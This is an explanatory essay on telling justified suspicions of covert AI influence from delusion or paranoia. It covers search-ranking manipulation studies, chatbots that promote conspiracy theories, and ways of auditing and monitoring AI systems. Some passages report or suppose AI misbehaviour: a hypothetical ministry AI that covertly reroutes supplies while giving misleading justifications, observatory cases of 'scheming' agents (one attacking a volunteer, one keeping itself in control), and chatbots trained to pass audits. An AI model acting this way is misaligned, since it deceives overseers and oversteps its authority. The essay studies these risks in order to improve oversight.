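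This mistake is especially likely with reports of covert AI influence because they resemble a well-known delusion. In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that their enemies were using a machine to put thoughts and feelings into them. The patients drew on whatever technology they had heard of to explain how it worked. One patient, whom Tausk called Natalija A., believed that a rejected suitor was controlling her through an electrical machine shaped like her own body. A person who says that a computer program is gradually changing what people think without their noticing can sound much like these patients, even when describing a published experiment.

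A belief's topic doesn't make it a delusion, though. *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* traces the modern concept to the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who stressed complete conviction, resistance to counterargument and impossible content. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a common criticism of the standard definition is that a delusion might happen to be true. A person can be ill and also right about a chatbot, so a diagnosis doesn't settle whether their suspicion is true.

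Pierre, a psychiatrist interviewed in The Carlat Report's *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, says that delusions tend to be about the person who has them and rarely seem plausible to others, while conspiracy theories are about the world and spread easily. This is a useful rule of thumb, but AI makes it a little less reliable because a chatbot can single somebody out, as the one in the advertising experiment did. Somebody who thinks a chatbot treats them differently can ask a friend to put the same questions to it from another account.

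Only a clinician who has talked to the person can make a diagnosis, and most people who suspect a company of slanting its chatbot have no mental illness. But someone who feels that an AI system is putting thoughts into their head or sending them private signals, and who is frightened or barely sleeping, should get medical help soon, whatever an audit of the system might find. Psychosis is treatable, and early treatment tends to improve recovery. A chatbot is a poor source of reassurance here because it tends to agree with its users.

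Ridicule can also discredit a suspicion, without any psychiatric diagnosis. Coady argues that the label "conspiracy theorist" leads listeners to give a person's word less weight than it deserves. Even Boudry, who defends a general suspicion of conspiracy theories, cites experiments suggesting that people use the label for whatever they already disbelieve. Someone who calls a claim "just a conspiracy theory" is therefore expressing an opinion and giving hardly any evidence about whether the claim is true.

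A person who reports a slant also has no single incident to point to, whereas Martha Mitchell could name a hotel, a guard and a date. If a chatbot favours rent control in 540 answers out of 1,000, each answer looks fine on its own, and the subtler the slant is, the more the complaint sounds like a mere feeling. The full count, with the questions and dates, is better evidence than a screenshot of the most irritating answer.

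### What Angleton's suspicion cost

Too much suspicion can be as damaging as too little. James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, had good reason to fear Soviet spies, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be one. In December 1961 the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and told the CIA that it had a mole. He also warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, so any later defector who contradicted him seemed to confirm the warning.

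Yuri Nosenko, who defected in 1964, was one of them. The CIA locked him up for more than three years, much of that time in solitary confinement, before concluding that he was genuine, though a few former officers never accepted this. David Wise's history *Molehunt* (1992) describes how the search for the mole spread to loyal officers and ruined careers. Peter Karlow came under suspicion partly because his surname began with K, which matched one of Golitsyn's clues. The agency forced him out in 1963 and compensated him about 25 years later. Its operations against the Soviet Union suffered badly because officers no longer trusted their own sources.

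Angleton never found a mole. Eventually one of his staff, Clare Petty, concluded that the mole might be Angleton himself, on the grounds that nobody had done more to paralyse the agency's Soviet work. Petty had no good evidence either, but he was using the same reasoning that Angleton had applied to everybody else.

Angleton was right that the KGB was trying to recruit CIA officers. In 1985 it succeeded with Aldrich Ames, and the agency took nine years to catch him. One explanation for the delay is that nobody wanted to repeat Angleton's hunt. False alarms can therefore protect a real spy later, and those about AI could likewise protect a slanted chatbot. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbots, anyone who acted on every flag would wrongly accuse the makers of 49 chatbots while catching 18 slanted ones. After the first few dozen retractions, most people would have stopped listening.

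### Did Google shift votes?

The psychologist Robert Epstein has made the best-known claim of this kind about a real company. His claim is hard to judge because part of the research behind it is good.

In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect*, which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched two candidates on a mock search engine that gave everyone the same web pages but ranked them to favour one candidate, the other or neither. Biased rankings raised the number of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, which could mean a rise from 50 people in 100 to 60. When the researchers placed a page favouring the other candidate near the top to disguise the bias, few or no participants noticed it.

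These experiments are good evidence that search rankings can influence people who know little about the candidates. The American participants were choosing between two Australian politicians. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign, who had plenty of other information. In a later study, warnings about the bias reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The warnings in the autocomplete experiments were less effective.

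Epstein then tried to find out what Google was showing real voters. Before the 2016 presidential election, 95 volunteers in 24 states let software record their election-related searches, and online workers rated the pages that came up. On average the results favoured Hillary Clinton, more so on Google than on Yahoo. Epstein told a Senate subcommittee in 2019 that this kind of bias had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Clinton. Donald Trump soon raised the figure to as many as 16 million and accused Google of manipulation. Google called the claim inaccurate and said it had never re-ranked or altered its results to manipulate political sentiment.

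Of the five claims, presence is not in dispute, since software ranks the results. The data also give some evidence of a slant, but the 95 volunteers were not a random sample of voters, and it is unclear what neutral results would have looked like. Most large newspapers opposed Trump in 2016, so a search engine that ranked pages by reputation could have favoured Clinton without any political aim. The finding also depends on how slant is measured. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson and other colleagues recorded the searches of 187 people and scored websites by the politics of the people who shared them. By this measure, results near the top of the page were less left-leaning than those near the bottom, so Google's ordering moved the average slightly to the right.

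In the 2016 data, volunteers who used Gmail, Google's email service, seemed to get much less biased search results than the others. Epstein and Robertson thought it plausible that Google had recognised these volunteers through their accounts and sent them unbiased results, though they acknowledged that they couldn't confirm this. They might be right, but this untested explanation treats a finding that should have lowered their confidence as evidence that Google was hiding its bias. They could test it by randomly assigning new volunteers to use Gmail or another email service.

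The 2.6 million figure comes from applying the results of experiments to the electorate, not from measuring an effect on votes, and such figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Take a hypothetical election in which 100 million people vote, 10% of them are undecided, and half of those see biased results. If 10% of the people who see them switch, that is 500,000 votes. If the effect fades to a seventh by election day, as the effect of the AI conversations about British policy did within months, it is about 70,000. If instead 20% of voters are undecided, all of them see biased results and the effect doesn't fade, it is 2 million.

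The weakest inference is that someone at Google ordered search results to be tilted politically. In 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google employees had discussed, in January 2017, changing search results to counter Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. Google said it had not acted on any of the ideas. The discussion makes it more believable that some employees would have liked to tilt the results, but it took place after the election and doesn't show that anyone did. Google keeps the details of its ranking system secret, but it would do so anyway to protect them from competitors and spammers, so the secrecy is hardly evidence that it is hiding such an order.

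Epstein later extended the monitoring to thousands of volunteers. Recording what ordinary people see is a sound idea and could support a claim about slant if outsiders could check the sample, the ratings and the neutral baseline. More volunteers wouldn't help establish the claims about votes or intent, which need different evidence.

### Asking a chatbot whether the suspicion is right

Many people who suspect an AI system of influencing them will ask an AI system about it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give a reason not to rely on its answer. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had each talk to a chatbot that argued for or against it.

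In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version did about as well in both directions. Participants rated the chatbots on each side as about equally unbiased, although the ones arguing for the theories made far more false claims. They also thought the chatbots promoting the theories argued better and were more collaborative, perhaps because people like having their hunches confirmed.

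Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease at 11. The chatbot could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out the context. Among newer models told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, whereas GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14.

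About nine in ten of the theories were false, so arguing against them mostly moved people towards the truth. The experiments didn't test true suspicions or suspicions about AI companies. But a chatbot that can make a false theory convincing could probably make a true one look foolish. A chatbot's reassurance is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the chatbot belongs to the company under suspicion. A user would do better to ask it for documents that other people can check.

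The effect was reversible, at least in the short term. In the first experiment, a second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and corrected its false claims. Their belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the second chatbot also moved people at least as far as the first had. The researchers measured these changes straight after the conversations, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

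People's willingness to post also did not always match their beliefs. In the last experiment, chatbots that argued against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while chatbots that argued for one had little effect on sharing. If this holds outside the laboratory, what people post would change noticeably if an AI system talked them out of a suspicion, but might hardly change if it spread one.

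### Telling the two apart

Tests of how somebody holds a suspicion can't show whether it is true. They can show how much weight that person's confidence deserves, and most people can apply them to themselves:

- Count the people who would have to be lying, and see whether the number grows each time somebody looks. Martha Mitchell's story needed a few campaign officials and a guard, and the number stayed small. Angleton's needed more traitors and false defectors every year.
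- Name somebody whose "no" would count. The journalist might accept a clean result from a tenants' union that tested the chatbot with its own questions. Someone who can't name anybody has reached the last step of Keeley's argument.
- Imagine the opposite result. If the Gmail users had received the most biased results, would that have counted as confirmation too?
- Change the actor. Someone who wouldn't accept the same evidence against a company they admire shouldn't accept it against one they dislike.
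- Look back at how the confidence has moved. A real search sometimes has disappointing results, and each of them should have lowered it, if only slightly.

A suspicion can pass all of these tests and still be improbable. Whether it is strong enough to act on then depends on the action. If an audit costs €500 and exposing a hidden slant would be worth €50,000 to the public, the audit is worth paying for at any probability above 1%, provided that it would catch the slant. An accusation requires a much higher probability, because a false one can hurt people. *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism* points out that accusing people of conspiracy does moral harm. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as staying silent about a real slant, nobody should make one when the probability is below 90%. At 5%, the journalist has good reason to keep testing the chatbot but should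 not accuse the company of manipulation.

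## Who could keep watch, and what would they need to see?

No single party can see enough to establish presence, slant, effect, direction and concealment. The company that runs a chatbot could come closest, because it holds the instructions and the logs, but it is also the most obvious suspect. Outsiders can test the answers and sometimes measure the effects. To find out who ordered a slant and whether they hid it, outsiders usually need a document, a witness or a legal right to look inside the company.

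| Watcher | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Instructions, training records, usage logs | Users' opinions, unless it surveys them; what people do with downloaded models | It might have to expose itself |
| Government or safety institute | Some models before release, and whatever the law lets it demand | Ordinary users' conversations | Officials may like a slant in their own favour |
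| Social network | Accounts, posting times, shared devices | Conversations with chatbots elsewhere | Fake accounts inflate its activity figures, and it may have a chatbot of its own |
| Outside researchers | Answers, public text, volunteers' opinions | Instructions and logs | They may rely on AI companies for access, funding or jobs |
| Journalists | Answers, leaks, sources in several organisations | Anything that nobody leaks | Alarming stories attract readers, and some publishers sue AI companies or sell them articles |
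| Insiders | Orders, and sometimes the reasons for them | Other teams' work | They may own shares or hold a grudge |
| Ordinary users | Their own screens | Everyone else's | They mostly notice slants they dislike |

An AI company can often find out faster than anyone else whether someone directed its model to slant its answers. In May 2025, xAI took about a day to trace Grok's remarks on South Africa to an edit in the system prompt. But outsiders had to take its word for this, and a company that had ordered a slant could find the order just as quickly and say nothing. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. The experts consistently advised treating AI companies as interested parties. This applies even to accurate safety reports, because a company can use transparency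 to compete for customers.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe a different conflict of interest in the American government. Federal staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work such as drafting memos, so a small slant in these models could affect what many decision-makers read. Every official body now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. Such agencies have good reason to look for a slant that favours the developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. The executive branch also controls chip export licences and large contracts, including four Pentagon agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, so a company might slant its model to please it without being asked.

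Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with legal authority to test these models. Their argument rests on incentives, as they give no example of an official seeking such a slant in an AI model. A congressional team would also answer to politicians, and might be less willing to look when the president's party controls Congress, but the other party usually holds nearly half the seats and would want to know. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentions a report that the White House may consider an independent regulator for AI models. Such a regulator would solve the problem only if the president couldn't easily dismiss its head.

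Outside researchers have less power. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with new models before release, while the cost of computing has soared. Even with more time, questioning a model may not be enough. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors found it only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data.

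Every watcher has some conflict of interest, so it helps to combine watchers whose interests differ. If a tenants' union and a landlords' association agree beforehand on what to ask the rent-control chatbot, neither can easily dismiss the result. An insider and a journalist also work well together, because the insider may have seen the order and the journalist can look for a second witness.

### Signs in public records

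Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can obtain, such as company filings, public contracts and social media posts. Bollinger and colleagues consider two ways of losing control of an AI system that this method might reveal. In one, the system escapes and acquires computers and money. The other, which they call institutional compromise, could happen without an escape and with abilities AI systems already have.

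In one example, a defence ministry gives an AI system access to its inventories, transport and budgets. The system pursues efficiency and starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats. Whenever someone asks, it gives a justification that satisfies them but hides how much it is deciding alone. Over six months, the ministry comes to depend on it. Nobody discovers that forward units are short of supplies until fighting breaks out.

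Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of observable trace. Several, such as unexpected network connections, mainly help to find an escaped system. These bear more on gradual drift:

- **Official records.** Purchases concentrate on fewer suppliers, budgets depart from the stated strategy, or small contract changes keep widening what the system may do. Bollinger and colleagues rate such records as easy to monitor but of only medium value.
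- **Justifications that don't match actions.** The system's explanations sound reasonable but leave out much of what it did. They rate this trace as more valuable and harder to monitor.
- **Public statements and staffing.** Executives stop saying "AI-assisted" and start saying "AI-driven", or advertisements for safety jobs disappear.
- **Weaker human oversight.** Staff approve the system's output without examining it. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports of military officers approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds.

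Many procurement and budget records go back decades, so investigators can see what was normal before AI arrived. But purchasing can also change because suppliers merge or ministers change their minds. Suppose purchases become more concentrated in 60% of ministries with a drifting AI system and in 40% of other ministries. Seeing that concentration would raise the estimated chance of drift in a ministry from 2% to about 3%. The evidence would be stronger if the change followed the arrival of the software in one ministry after another, a pattern that seemed to appear among German petrol stations.

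Bollinger and colleagues state that they couldn't validate the method against real incidents because nobody has confirmed any. Their ratings are therefore informed opinions, and the method's error rates are unknown. Researchers could partly test it on old procurement scandals by giving investigators records from corrupt and honest departments and seeing whether they could tell which were which. The paper also leaves out people who deliberately misuse AI, so it is relevant to learned aims and unintended drift but not to a company that orders a slant in its AI's output.

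### What the observatory collects

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already monitors one of the 12 traces, users' own reports, through its Loss of Control Observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory looks for "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Its software collects posts on X that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a conversation.

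Between October 2025 and March 2026, the software collected about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and screenshots and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and after merging reports of the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, a score that allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour, and only 30 scored 7 or more.

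Claude also does most of the verification. The researchers instruct it to give lower scores to jokes, promotions, experiments and anything that an ordinary error would explain equally well, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. They look into the background of some cases themselves. In the highest-scoring one, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which hadn't called for the attack. A link to a shared conversation is reliable evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting whoever posted it when a case requires more certainty.

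To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. These are good results, but 52 posts are far too few to measure rare mistakes. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 500 of the innocent posts that reached it, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

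Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. AI systems may have started misbehaving more often, or more people may have started using agents that can delete files. The observatory can't tell which, because it doesn't know how many conversations went well. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the rise has continued, with more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the June figure. Eastern Eye (2026) put the year's total at more than 1,600 by August and reported that software developers had posted most of the cases.

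The observatory records a case only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts it on X. Users notice a deleted database, but most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. The observatory is therefore poorly suited to finding covert influence, although a few of its cases resemble it. In one, an AI agent recommended a technical design that kept the agent itself in charge of other programs. When the user objected, the agent admitted to a "control bias", but that admission is weak evidence, as are Grok's accounts of itself.

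Bollinger and colleagues rank this kind of monitoring among the most promising, but their opinion isn't fully independent, because Shaffer Shane advised them on the paper.

### A workable programme

A programme for detecting covert influence would need to collect ordinary conversations as well as alarming ones, and to start before anyone suspected anything. Most of the methods it would need already exist. Suppose a university wants to monitor the rent-control chatbot.

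It would begin by putting a fixed set of questions to every new version of the chatbot, in every mode that users can choose. It should publish half of the questions so that others can repeat the test, and keep the other half secret. If the answers to the published questions stayed balanced while the answers to the secret ones drifted, the company might have trained the chatbot to pass the test. That would be some evidence of concealment, though the published questions might have ended up in the training data by accident.

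Test questions can't show what the chatbot tells real users, so the university would also ask a random sample of users to donate their conversations. Robert Epstein's volunteers did something similar with search results. Donors should hand over all their conversations on the chosen subjects, not just the striking ones, so that the university also learns how often nothing was wrong. If they download their records months later, the company can't know in advance whose conversations to keep free of covert influence. If landlords are 1% of users, a panel of 5,000 would include about 50, which might be enough to raise a suspicion that the university could then test properly. People who agree to share may differ from people who refuse, and the university would have to remove private details.

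An independent archive should keep every old version of the chatbot along with its standing instructions, so that auditors can still run a comparison if someone becomes suspicious years later. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code computed from the file that would change if even one word of the file did. If a court later ordered the company to hand over the instructions, anyone could check whether they matched the fingerprint from that day. A dishonest company could still fingerprint a harmless file and use another. To check for this, auditors could compare the archived version's answers with conversations donated by users from the same week.

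To measure the effect on opinion, the company would keep a random 1% of users (a million people if it has 100 million users) on the old version for three months after each update, and the university would survey both groups. The company would still give everyone urgent security fixes. Like a paired audit, this design would miss a slant that both versions share. A council could run a similar test by leaving AI out of a random tenth of its decisions.

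Finally, the university should publish its criteria for an alarm before collecting any data. If it tests 50 subjects every month, it gets 600 results a year, and about 30 of them would cross the usual 5% threshold even if nothing had changed. If it retested each of those with new questions and a 1% threshold, a false alarm would cross both thresholds only about once every three years. The criteria should also state what an alarm would justify. A result that crosses both thresholds might justify asking the company to disclose its instructions, but not accusing it of ordering the slant.

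| Part of the programme | Claims it mainly serves | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions for every version | Slant | Nobody, if the chatbot is open to the public |
| Donated conversations | Presence, and slant in real use | Users |
| Archived versions and instructions | Slant, direction and concealment | The company |
| Groups kept unexposed at random | Effect | The company |
| Published criteria for an alarm | All five, by limiting false alarms and excuses | The university |

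The university could start on the questions and the donated conversations at once, but the archive and the unexposed groups would require a willing company or a law.

### What the law provides in late 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers an unusually strong right to see internal data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by the authorities have been able to request data from very large online platforms and search engines (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026). Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). Regulators have a separate right to request data (van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, 2025).

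Access has been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers report significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. Platforms also have reasons to resist. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* discusses how the Commission interpreted the rules in that decision.

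These rights cover platforms and search engines. They should cover Grok's public replies on X, but they cover a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates it, or its search function, as a very large service. Researchers can request existing data, but they can't make a company run an experiment.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The stealth chatbot in the UBI experiment would be a hard case if a company released it. It was secretly instructed to persuade, but a shift of 0.034 SD is hardly a material distortion of behaviour, and a slightly different opinion about basic income isn't obviously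 a significant harm. The Act works better against strong effects on identifiable people than against a slight slant that matters mainly because it reaches millions.

Even a clear violation might go unnoticed. Srivastav and colleagues argue that such bans will remain hard to enforce until auditors have better ways of finding rare manipulation. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI asks them to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation" by their most powerful models, but they do much of the assessment themselves.

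American state AI safety laws focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a chatbot slightly favouring one political party wouldn't count. Its whistleblower protections have a similar focus and probably wouldn't cover an engineer who reported a political slant. Auditors checking whether a company follows its own safety framework would look for slants only if the framework mentioned them.

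This gap exists partly because incident reporting relies on events. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. A gradual slant may never produce an event that anyone could report.

None of these laws requires a company to keep old versions of its chatbot available for outside testing, leave a random group of users unexposed, measure whether an update changed people's political opinions, or publish every change to the chatbot's standing instructions. A company could comply with all of them and still leave outsiders unable to show who had ordered a slant or how the slant had affected public opinion.

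### Using AI to watch AI

People can't read millions of conversations, so most large monitoring schemes rely on AI. Bollinger and colleagues argue that any workable system for detecting loss of control must use AI for the first pass, with people judging what it flags. But people would then see only the cases the AI flagged. If the monitor shares the slant it is meant to detect, it will classify the slanted answers as normal. The observatory has a version of this problem, because it uses Claude to score reports that are often about Claude. Its researchers could check for favouritism by comparing Claude's scores with human scores, separately for reports about Claude and reports about its rivals.

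AI models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Using monitors from several companies helps, but shared blind spots limit the benefit. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of slanted answers. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. If half of each monitor's misses came from a shared blind spot, about 5% would get past both, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would never bring the figure below 5%. An auditor can at least run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the company under investigation can't alter it between tests.

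Human spot checks should include answers that the AI monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Reading a random sample may not achieve much, since people rarely recognise a slant in a single answer. It is better to plant deliberately slanted answers and count how many the monitor catches. Airports test their staff similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Planted cases would also show whether human reviewers had started approving everything within 20 seconds. However, they measure only how well the monitor catches the kinds of slant that somebody thought to plant. Human reviewers also stop being an independent check if they ask a chatbot to summarise the answers.

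Physical records provide a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Many American states check their voting machines by counting a sample of paper ballots by hand, which can reveal a wrong count even if nobody understands the software. A council that uses AI to award repair grants could keep the paper applications and have staff decide a random sample again without AI, which could reveal an unusual pattern in the AI's decisions. A researcher could check a chatbot's claims about rents against signed leases. Physical records are much less useful for detecting a change in opinion, because a ballot records how somebody voted but not what persuaded them.
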